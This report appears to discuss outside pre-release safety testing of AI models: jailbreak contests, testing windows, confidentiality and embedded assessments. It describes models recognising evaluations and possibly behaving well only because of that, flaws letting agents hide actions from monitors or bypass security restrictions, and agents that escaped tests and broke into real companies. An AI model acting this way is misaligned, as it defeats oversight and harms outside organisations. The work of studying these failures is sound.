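A weak test hardly changes the estimate. Even when a test that would find 95% of such faults finds none, there is still nearly a one in three chance that the system has one.

Nobody knows these detection rates for real tests, but a company could estimate them. It could put ten faults that it has already fixed back into a private test version, without telling the testers, and count how many they find. If they find only three, their failure to find anything new is weak evidence that no other faults exist. The old faults are probably easier to find than the unknown ones, so the estimate will probably be too high.

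The claims about Fable 5 show that a report of "no universal jailbreak" does not mean that the safeguards are unbroken. SC Media reports that a public contest before the launch produced about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours, with no universal jailbreak and two that worked only on specific, fairly simple tasks. A private contest with 2,000 submissions produced none. The Amazon bypass came to light within three days of the launch, but it was narrow, so on 30 June Anthropic could still say that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

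The effort behind those figures is also smaller than it looks. A rate of 100 attempts an hour means one every 36 seconds, so many were probably automated or minor variations of one another. The 1,000 hours are a better measure of effort, but 500 curious people could match them after a release by spending two hours each. OpenAI reports more than 5,000 hours of testing for its biological safeguards, across three campaigns.

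*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends treating an AI evaluation like a laboratory experiment and asking what it measured and which claims that supports. In biology, for example, a model that can spot errors planted in published laboratory protocols may not be able to help someone whose own experiment has failed. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the specific settings of a test.

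Testers can make a negative result more precise by estimating how much an attack would cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, compares the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The group found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Readers can compare that figure with what a particular attacker might be able to spend.

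But the price applies only to the attacks that the group tried. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that somebody found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol that got the model to help with cyberattacks. Both results can be true, because the successful attack may have cost more than $14,000, used a method that FAR.AI didn't try, or worked only for cyber requests.

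Reports of successful attacks should also include how much effort they took. For certain kinds of malicious request, UK AISI found that the later of two models released six months apart took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak. A report that only called both models "vulnerable" would hide that improvement.

A test that finds no problem is least reliable when the result depends on the model's good behaviour. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception may recognise a test and behave well until its release. A company that finds no sign of deception in its model therefore needs to show why the model wouldn't have recognised the test. This matters less for a separate filter that scores text, since the filter doesn't adapt its behaviour to the test, so a company that finds no gap in its filters mostly needs to show that the testers tried hard enough.

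### What a report needs to include

Ahmad and colleagues suggest that a developer might disclose which versions people tested and when, the subjects they covered, the testers' backgrounds, and examples that influenced decisions. This is a good start, but readers need more to judge how far a finding applies to real attackers.

| Detail | What readers can't judge without it |
|---|---|
| Exact versions of the model and safeguards, and any changes since | Whether the finding applies to the product on sale |
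| Which safeguards and bans were on | Whether an ordinary user would have got as far |
| What the testers knew and could see | How much inside knowledge helped them |
| Number and skills of testers; hours, attempts and money spent | How hard they tried, and what an attacker might have to spend |
| The tasks, and what counted as success | Whether "no universal jailbreak" leaves room for narrow ones |
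| Successes and total attempts | How reliable the attack is |
| Flags during development and in each use | How much bans would help |
| Results of repeating the attack with ordinary access | Whether the fault exists for real attackers |
| Parts of the system that nobody tested | Where a negative result has no bearing |

A sentence such as "outside experts found no universal jailbreak" includes almost none of this. A company could instead write that six testers with the architecture documents spent 400 hours on the release version with bans turned off, tried 20 biology tasks, found no method that worked on more than three of them, and didn't test uploaded files. Readers would then know that the testers worked under favourable conditions and that some narrow attacks might exist.

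## How much time testers get

Developers often don't publish how long outside testers had with a model before its release. Most of the recent test periods on record lasted between three working days and three weeks. They are hard to compare because some sources count the days a tester had access and others count the days the tester worked. A period that starts with the first checkpoint may also include days before the final model existed.

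### Documented windows

The Claude Opus 4.6 rows in the table come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. The other rows come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which collects figures from system cards and evaluators' reports. These rows are less certain because an AI model drafted the list, with spot checks and corrections, and miclchen advises anyone who needs verified information to consult the originals. However, Charnock and colleagues also report that UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

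| Model and release | Tester | Access | Time spent testing | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | – | Earlier checkpoint |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | From 10 July | 3 weeks | First checkpoint arrived on 10 July |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | From 22 September | Less than a week | Early checkpoint |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | From 4 November | 2 weeks | First checkpoint arrived on 4 November |
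| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | – | 8 days from 13 November | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | One week | At least 2–3 days of red teaming | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | – | 3 working days | Early checkpoint |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | One week | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | From 24 January | Preliminary tests only | Checkpoints arrived on 24 and 26 January |
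| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | – | 8 days (2–9 April) | Two pre-release checkpoints |

A dash means the source gives no separate figure. Many other models had outside tests of unknown length, so these test periods may not be typical. The list stops in April 2026.

According to miclchen, OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini lists 15 days for METR's work, while METR's own report gives three weeks. Both are probably right, since three weeks contain 15 working days.

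The company also needs time to act on what testers report. METR shared preliminary results on GPT-5 on Friday 1 August 2025, and OpenAI released the model the following Thursday, leaving three working days in between. UK AISI's eight-day test of Claude Opus 4.5 left one working day before the launch if those were calendar days, but ended on launch day if they were working days.

Some faults can be fixed quickly. OpenAI had a fix in place for CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent within one business day. But Claude Fable 5 was off the market for 19 days before it returned with a new classifier. A company that learns of a fault like that just before a launch has to delay the release or accept the risk.

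### What testers do with the time

An outside evaluation has roughly five stages: setup, first runs, debugging, new tests and review. During setup, testers connect their software to the model and check their permissions, request limits and model version. This may take hours for a team that tested the developer's previous model and days for a new team, and security checks can add more time. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that vetting and escorting evaluators may slow a review.

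The first runs normally use tests that the team already has. The team then debugs them, because a flaw in the test may have caused a low score. When Anthropic compared several models' results on its own autonomy tests, it found grading failures, answer-formatting problems and other gaps that could have affected the scores. It believes these problems didn't change the overall findings, partly because it ran each test 30 times. An outside team with time for only one run per task can't rely on repeated runs.

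Anthropic was also short of time, and its staff used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that was evaluating Opus 4.6. The company acknowledges that a misaligned model (one pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) could exploit this arrangement, but thinks the risk was small in this case. The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Opus 4.6* that capabilities are advancing much faster than Anthropic can maintain its formal testing procedures. If the developer has trouble keeping up, an outside team that gets the model for a week will have more trouble.

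Testers run new tests to investigate whatever the first runs leave unexplained, which may require writing tasks, building scaffolding or recruiting participants. They then read transcripts, check the statistics and agree with the developer on what to publish.

Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, adapt old ones, build their own scaffolding or rerun failed tests. They rely instead on basic prompting, simple red teaming and public benchmarks, which often reveal only obvious vulnerabilities. By that standard, all the testing periods in the table were short.

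Dropping these stages can make a model look less capable than it is. In one of Anthropic's automated tests, Opus 4.6 performed more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold as with the standard one. A team without time to build a better scaffold would have measured less than half of that performance.

Tests with human participants are especially hard to fit into the time available. Anthropic ran trials in which PhD-level experts used a model to help write a difficult virology protocol. Participants scored an average of 0.50 with two days on Claude Opus 4, 0.61 with four days on Opus 4.5 and 0.52 with three days on Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 looked less helpful than its predecessor, but its users had one day less, and Anthropic acknowledges that the trial conditions may explain some of the difference. A three-day trial like the one for Opus 4.6 would have taken all of UK AISI's three working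 days, leaving no time to grade the answers.

More time also helps testers catch rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1 of every 1,000 runs, and a team can make 200 runs a day after one day of setup. In three days, the team makes 400 runs and has a 33% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. In 20 days, it makes 3,800 runs and has a 98% chance. The developer could give the three-day team about the same chance by allowing it ten times as many requests. But extra requests don't replace the days it takes to design a new experiment, and Apollo Research needed new experiments for Claude Opus 4.6.

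### Apollo's decision on Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo received an early checkpoint on Saturday 24 January 2026 and another on Monday 26 January. Its preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment. However, the model frequently wrote that it thought it was being evaluated, and it may have behaved well only because of this.

Apollo concluded that it couldn't learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. It expected these to take significant time, so it decided not to give a formal assessment. The summary it co-wrote for Anthropic's system card adds that Apollo's testing is not evidence for or against the model's alignment.

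This was a sensible decision because, if Apollo had published "we found no egregious misalignment" with a few caveats, many readers would have taken it as a pass.

UK AISI faced a similar problem with the same model and did publish results. In its three working days it looked for attempts to sabotage AI safety research and found none. It also compared Opus 4.6 with two older models. Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, against about 11% for each of the others. Yet when AISI showed it two conversations and asked which was a test, it chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5 and 62% for Sonnet 4.5. So the model was better at recognising tests and mentioned them less. (Apollo saw high levels of such remarks, so the rate evidently depends on the test or the checkpoint.)

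AISI warned that it had tried only a limited number of sabotage scenarios and that the model's awareness of tests complicated the findings. It later confirmed that its conclusions appeared to hold for the final model. Three days were enough for this work partly because AISI had a narrow question and its own set of tasks to run, but the experiments Apollo had in mind would have taken longer.

The forum post *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* complains that Anthropic buried Apollo's lack of a result as a procedural footnote. The complaint is partly fair, because Anthropic released the model with Apollo's question still open. But Anthropic gives the episode its own subsection in the system card and admits there that the work was inconclusive.

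The post also attributes the outcome entirely to evaluation awareness, whereas Apollo also mentions time. If awareness were the only obstacle, more time would not have helped. But Apollo believed that further experiments might help, so Anthropic could have improved the odds by involving it earlier. miclchen reports that Apollo's testing time was shorter than the 12 days between the first checkpoint and the release, though the system card gives no figure.

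### The norm of 20 business days

The EU Code and AEF-1, an evaluators' standard, both use 20 business days, or four weeks, as a reference point. miclchen quotes the Code as calling a period of at least that length "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published in 2025, sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. It describes at least 20 business days as "often necessary" to complete the stages of an evaluation when the system is "substantially novel".

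"Most" and "often" allow for both shorter and longer tests, so a short test doesn't automatically breach the Code. Repeating an old test on a minor update may reasonably take a few days, while a difficult new experiment may take more than four weeks. Charnock and colleagues say in one passage that the Code "requires" 20 business days for most evaluations, which is stronger than the wording miclchen quotes.

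It can also be hard to tell whether a system is substantially novel. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, while its predecessor scored 80.9%. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, it scored 68.8% and its predecessor 37.6%. A developer could cite the first result to call the model a routine update, but testers would be right to cite the second as evidence that it is substantially novel.

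Most of the documented testing windows are far shorter than the norm of 20 working days. UK AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6, and METR had two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. GPT-5 came closest. There were exactly 20 weekdays from the arrival of METR's first checkpoint to the day before the release, but it's unclear whether METR kept its access throughout, and it shared its preliminary results on the 17th of those days. The GPT-4.5 test took place before the Code existed.

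A count of days also leaves out the size of the team. Two people working for 20 days and eight people working for five both put in 40 person-days. But the larger team can't debug a test before running it, or design a follow-up before seeing the first results. Extra staff help most with work that people can do in parallel, such as reading transcripts or trying different attacks.

### Why windows are short, and whether they need to be

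A longer test may delay a release, and the developer's staff must set up access, watch for misuse and answer questions, often while they are also preparing the launch. Short tests take less staff time and, as Charnock and colleagues accept, can still give some confidence that a model hasn't crossed a dangerous threshold.

Outside assessments can complement companies' own assessments of capabilities and safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of major developers, says they should be used "where appropriate" and be "fit-for-purpose", which is a reasonable argument against setting one fixed period for every test. But if developers alone decide how long is appropriate, they have an incentive to choose less time, because a delay hurts their business while other people bear much of the risk from a missed danger.

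Developers can reduce the staff costs. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation, and following a common standard such as AEF-1 so that the two sides spend less time negotiating terms. Inviting the same testers back would also help, since they would already have their software working.

A harder problem is that the model may change during a long test, which can make the results out of date. Developers could avoid much of this problem by splitting the testing period in two. Testers might spend 15 business days building and debugging their tests on an early checkpoint, then five repeating the most important ones on the release candidate. If the release candidate is normally ready a week before launch, this needn't delay the launch.

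Developers already do parts of this. Anthropic tested several checkpoints of Opus 4.6 during training, including helpful-only versions, and used the highest score from any of them to assess the model's capabilities. According to miclchen, OpenAI gave red teamers successive versions of GPT-4o from early March 2024, about ten weeks before the launch, and the work continued until late June. Individual testers may have had much less time. A dangerous ability might appear only in the final version, so testers would have to keep some of the last five days for exploring that version.

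Another solution is to stop organising testing around launches. OpenAI says it deliberately didn't tie UK AISI's work on its biological safeguards to an individual launch, and that ongoing collaborations can be deeper and more valuable than one-off tests before a release. That is plausible, because testers set up once, keep what they learn about the system, and don't have to abandon a half-finished test at launch. Embedding testers with a developer for months would have similar benefits.

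Ongoing work suits safeguards particularly well, because a company can use the same filters and monitors with several models. It's less useful for a question like Apollo's, which concerned the behaviour of one new model. If Apollo had spent the previous autumn designing better tests on Claude Opus 4.5, it might have had them ready by January, but it would still have needed time with Opus 4.6 to run them.

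## Confidentiality, publication and independence

Testers who finish an evaluation in time may still not be allowed to publish it. They normally sign a non-disclosure agreement, a contract requiring them to keep what they learn secret, and the developer often has to approve their reports. Readers of such a report need to know what the testers had to leave out and whether they were allowed to say that they had left something out.

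### What testers sign

In November 2025 OpenAI published three excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors. The company calls them illustrative, so an individual tester's contract may differ. The excerpts probably come from at least two contracts, since the third uses different names for the parties.

The first excerpt lets testers use their work for research, teaching and academic publication, on three conditions. The use can't be commercial or disclose confidential information without OpenAI's written permission, and OpenAI has to approve the text in writing beforehand. Confidential information includes OpenAI's non-public models, everything those models produce, and anything the tester creates or discovers by using them.

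The second excerpt extends confidentiality to all of the tester's work product and to the terms of the agreement. A tester therefore also needs permission to tell readers about the restrictions.

The third excerpt has looser terms. Testers must generally keep information confidential for two years after OpenAI shares it, and trade secrets for as long as they remain trade secrets. They can include results from a version that OpenAI has made generally available in non-commercial research without OpenAI's approval. They can also disclose information under a court order if they try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

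### Before release, after release and never

| Version the tester used | Under the first two excerpts | Under the third excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet released | Only what OpenAI approves in writing | The same, for up to two years (longer for trade secrets) |
| Now on public release | The model's outputs are no longer secret in themselves, but OpenAI must still approve the text | Non-commercial research needs no approval |
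| A checkpoint or special version of a model that is now public | Only what OpenAI approves in writing | The same, for up to two years (longer for trade secrets) |
| Never released in any form | Only what OpenAI approves, with no end date in the excerpts | The same, for up to two years (longer for trade secrets) |

The third row affects a lot of testing because OpenAI's definition of a non-public model covers individual versions and snapshots, and outside testers often get early checkpoints.

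Testers have the weakest publication rights over the results that require special access. Suppose a biologist finds in July that a helpful-only model gives excellent advice on growing a dangerous virus, and OpenAI releases the protected model in August. The finding stays confidential because the helpful-only version is still unreleased. The biologist can repeat the test on the public product, but the safeguards will probably block it, and then the biologist can publish only the refusal.

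A jailbreak is easier to publish, because the tester can try it again on the released product. But if the tester used a confidential architecture document to design it, explaining why it works might disclose the document's contents.

A model that is never released to the public is the hardest case. A company might cancel it because of what the testers found, or keep it for its own staff. If OpenAI shared information about such a model on 1 March 2026, the tester could discuss it from 1 March 2028 under the two-year limit, unless OpenAI considered it a trade secret. By then the finding would be mostly of historical interest.

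OpenAI has approved reports, including METR's and Irregular's on GPT-5 and Apollo Research's on o1. It describes its review as a check on confidentiality and factual accuracy. But METR (2026) begins its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, with a note that the company's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text because METR had received sensitive information. A communications team has concerns besides accuracy, though the note doesn't show that anyone softened the report.

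OpenAI also controls its own summaries of outside assessors' work. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with AI risks, the company said it reports their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant".

These terms are hard to compare with other developers' because OpenAI appears to be unusual in publishing any contract language. Anthropic has disclosed some of its financial arrangements with evaluators but doesn't seem to have published equivalent clauses on unreleased models.

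### Who pays

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, either in money or by covering the cost of using its models, though some decline. According to the company, payment never depends on the results, which rules out the most direct financial pressure. But assessors may still feel pressure to please the company if they hope for another contract.

If a testing firm has a 90% chance of getting another contract after each job, it can expect nine more on average. If a harsh report lowers that chance to 60% for that one contract decision, the average falls to six, even though the firm still receives its full fee for the report.

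Testers who refuse payment have a milder version of this problem, because they still need the developer's permission to work. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the non-profit and its staff take no money for the project. OpenAI does cover computing costs and provide devices and desks.

The largest known payment is Anthropic's to the consulting company Accenture. *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) reports Anthropic's September 2026 announcement that it would embed Accenture evaluators and pay the firm at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the biggest corporate user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In the same announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that the money should come from a pooled fund or from government, and said that neither source exists yet.

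A pooled fund would prevent any single developer from punishing a tester by withholding fees. Testers would still depend on developers for access, and only a legal right to test or a long-term agreement could remove that dependence.

### Should the developer see the report first?

There are good reasons to let a developer read a report before the public does. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI to examine the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. Another might have let Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, bypass security restrictions and act with its user's full permissions.

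Publishing either flaw before OpenAI had fixed it would have been reckless. Some details remain dangerous even after a fix, such as a method of extracting weapons advice that might work on another company's model. A developer that expected its confidential designs to be published would share fewer of them, which would make the testing worse. Companies already worry that evaluators who work inside their offices could take secrets to a rival.

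The same pilot also shows how confidentiality limits what readers can learn. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose those redactions. Readers therefore can't tell how much is missing. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes, so the public has only the company's word for them. METR and Redwood expected more transparency in future evaluations.

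A right of approval also lets a company disclose results selectively. Suppose a company commissions 20 tests and half of them find a serious fault. It approves all ten favourable reports but only five of the ten unfavourable ones. Readers then see 15 reports, a third of which describe a serious fault, and none of which contains anything false. There is no evidence that OpenAI has done this, but under terms like those in the first two excerpts, outsiders could not easily find out.

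A public register of commissioned tests would reduce the problem. Readers who knew that the company had commissioned 20 tests and published 15 could work out that between 25% and 50% had found serious faults. A register would also show which reports were missing, so people could ask about them.

If testers mark each redaction in a report and state whether the missing part supports their main conclusion, readers can at least adjust their confidence in that conclusion.

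Publication deadlines limit how long a company can delay a report. Delay can be as effective as refusing publication if the report appears a month after the launch it should have influenced. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives those companies 90 days before it publishes the details. This rule would need changes for AI, because a company can retrain a classifier in weeks but may never be able to eliminate jailbreaks. A better rule would set a deadline for publishing the finding and let testers withhold the method for longer. For a test before release, the deadline would also have to be short enough for the finding to be published when the model is released.

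### The promise of "employee-like access"

In 2026, evaluators and developers began to argue about much deeper access. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit investigated. According to Mother Jones, they initially spent two days on OpenAI's premises, and six in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

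Anthropic then pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, giving evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish.

OpenAI's announcement ten days later was more cautious. The company said outside groups would be able to assess models during training as well as before launch, and might do the most sensitive work in its offices. OpenAI named no partners and set no terms, though Constantin reports that it was talking to METR and Redwood.

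On the same day, OpenAI published its principles for this work, written by Lama Ahmad, who leads its collaboration with outside safety experts. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the principles are based on safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company is adequately managing an activity's risks. Each case consists of specific claims that can be tested against evidence, and must state its assumptions and the remaining risks. OpenAI wants assessors to check whether the evidence is sound, whether staff followed the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewards deception. It also wants them to attack its safeguards with grey-box access.

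The principles would give developers time to fix findings before publication and let them request redactions. This is reasonable, but narrower than an unconditional right to publish.

### The four agreements of November 2026

OpenAI announced the first agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table describes the work of the four organisations. METR is examining reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour.

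| Assessor | Subject | Scale and plans |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A second, broader assessment of monitoring depends on agreement about its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a follow-up of about eight weeks planned for early 2027 |
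| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

These assessors can see material that most outside testers never see. IT Pro quotes OpenAI's list of possible resources, which includes checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. But OpenAI decides what each group needs. Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, specific models and set periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI can refuse. Transluce will then report what it asked for, what it got and how this affected its conclusions.

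OpenAI also approves the Transluce staff who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Its general protocols cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Screening makes sense for people who will see a company's most valuable secrets, but it would also let a company exclude an inconvenient critic.

### Redactions, attestations and interviews

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to describe its own limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement. This right is a clear improvement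 on the summer pilot, in which METR and Redwood couldn't disclose redactions independently.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will have access to at least one such model. If that model deceives its testers and the released models don't, the public report can't include the worse result.

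The complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee. The committee is independent of OpenAI's executives but belongs to the same organisation, so reporting to it is no substitute for reporting to a regulator or the public.

The rules are strictest about what assessors learn from conversations. As thezvi quotes them, Apollo can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week in October. Apollo can report this if it finds the gap in the monitor's logs. Without logs, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how that limits the conclusions,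 but it presumably can't publish what the engineer said.

This rule has some justification, since an employee may be mistaken or repeating a rumour. However, it gives the company the most control over information it hasn't written down.

OpenAI selects the employees Apollo can speak to, though Apollo can suggest candidates. If any other employee contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who wants to report a problem without OpenAI's knowledge would therefore be unwise to contact the assessors.

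### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She considers interviews important because employees can tell outsiders what they are missing. Access to Slack would also help because staff often mention problems to one another that never reach a formal report.

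Critics also object to the choice of subjects. In October METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour and asked to analyse internal incidents. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was less extensive. thezvi points out that none of the four projects mainly checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He still welcomes the agreements and considers all four groups good choices, although he thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work.

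Mother Jones argues that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI the final say over so much of its scope, or set different terms for each assessor. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. Different terms can be justified, because examining training data requires different access from examining alignment tests. But they make it harder to tell which restrictions are necessary and which result from one group's weaker bargaining position.

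OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time and share what it learns. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, and that there is a process for getting statements about things they learn informally. Ahmad called the access deep and said it covered the tools and models most important for assessing the relevant safety claims.

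The access may well be deep by the standards of earlier testing, as Ahmad says, but it isn't what Altman promised. Transluce, which has an interest in staying on good terms with OpenAI, says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

The disagreement continued after the work was announced. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo considered the limits too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering one part of one model's training. Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result. The article shows that Apollo felt free to complain while the pilot was still running, but it's weak evidence of a broken agreement because it doesn't make clear whether OpenAI tightened the terms after signing or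 Apollo was objecting to the original ones.

Anthropic seems to have come closer to its pledge in October, when it gave a six-person METR team employee-level access. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* collects mostly favourable reactions from security professionals. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, objected that six people can't audit a leading AI company. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to bank supervision, but Krell pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience.

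His objection applies to any small team, however good its access. An employee has learned over months of work which documents matter, but six newcomers have to read the internal reports and design their own tests at the same time.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October, while OpenAI was still negotiating with evaluators, news emerged that it had dismissed three members of its safety team. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*, gives both sides. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was METR's technical point of contact. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager.

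OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. It later told Fortune, the magazine Forlini writes for, that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear violations of its policies. It didn't disclose the details or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

Korbak said OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He added that talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company's stated reason in her case was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and the IT department hadn't acted on her request to remove it.

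In a joint letter of 8 October, the three denied any wrongdoing in their contact with METR. They also denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model to a news site. They feared that the company would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors less access.

The public evidence doesn't settle whether contact with evaluators led to the dismissals. Only Korbak reports that OpenAI gave him that reason, and Wang's account of her own dismissal suggests a different one. The two sides may agree on some facts, since a company can approve of an employee talking to evaluators and still object to what he told them. Outsiders can't judge whether such an objection was fair without knowing the specific allegations.

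OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, so the worst of the three researchers' fears didn't come true. The agreement was narrower than METR wanted, but OpenAI might have preferred a narrow scope anyway.

The dismissals may affect later assessments, whatever the reason for them. An engineer who has seen METR's main contact lose his job may say less in an interview, and an assessor cannot measure what people choose not to say. OpenAI could reduce this risk by publishing clear rules on what employees may tell an assessor and promising not to punish anyone who follows them.

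### Researchers without an invitation

Many people test AI models without any agreement beyond the ordinary terms of service. They can publish without a developer's approval, and they have no preview access to lose. But they can usually test a model only after its release, and they have less protection if the developer objects to their methods.

A researcher who tries to get harmful answers from a chatbot may be breaking its terms of service, which often forbid bypassing the safeguards. The company can close the account and may be able to sue. The researcher also runs some risk under laws against unauthorised access to computers. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal law of this kind, but that policy doesn't stop a company from bringing a civil case. It's also unclear how far "security research" covers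 work such as checking a model for dangerous medical advice.

Some developers invite reports from strangers. OpenAI, for example, encourages good-faith vulnerability research and runs a bug bounty, which pays people who report security flaws. But the bounty may not cover research on bias or harmful advice, and payment for a successful report doesn't help a researcher whose account the company closes partway through the work.

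In 2024 a group of researchers led by Shayne Longpre proposed a safe harbour, a public commitment by developers to protect good-faith safety research. The legal part is a promise not to take action against researchers who follow the company's rules for disclosing flaws, and the technical part is a promise not to suspend their accounts for the testing.

The technical promise is harder to keep, because a criminal can also claim to be a researcher. A company that believed every claim could not enforce its bans. Longpre and his colleagues suggested that trusted outside institutions, such as universities, could vet researchers in advance, or that companies could offer a transparent appeal after a suspension. Vetting in advance prevents interruptions but favours people affiliated with an institution. An appeal is open to everyone, but the researcher may lose weeks of work waiting for a decision.

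Under the EU Code, companies promise not to retaliate against evaluators, but this safe harbour covers only tests after release. A broader version would need to specify researchers' obligations. At a minimum, they should avoid other people's data, stop once they have enough evidence of a flaw, and give the company a fixed period to respond before they publish. In exchange, the company would give up the power to veto publication, which companies keep in many of their agreements with invited testers.

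## How pre-release testing can cause harm

Confidentiality contracts can discourage testers from leaking information about an unreleased model, but they don't prevent theft. A company that gives outsiders access also has to protect its documents, its logins and the least restricted versions of the model, and make sure that an AI agent under test can't reach anything outside the test. This containment failed repeatedly in 2026, and agents broke into real companies.

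### Leaked documents and findings

A leaked architecture document shows an attacker where to look for weaknesses, and a leaked report on an unfixed jailbreak may contain a complete attack. Charnock and colleagues point out that testers who can fine-tune a model and study its classifiers will learn how to get past them. A tester who sees the probabilities behind a model's output can also work out some details of its size and architecture, which competitors would like to know.

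The clearest recent example involved more mundane information, such as naming conventions, that a company probably wouldn't think to protect first. Hackers stole about 4 terabytes of data from Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, the data showed how Anthropic organised its files and named its earlier models. A group of outsiders used this to guess where to find Claude Mythos Preview online.

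Findings can also endanger people outside the company. When Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into other organisations during tests, it prepared one redacted transcript for publication and held back the others to protect the victims.

A developer can reduce these risks by keeping the working attack in a separate file from the summary of the finding, since only the engineers who fix the fault need the attack.

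### Stolen and shared logins

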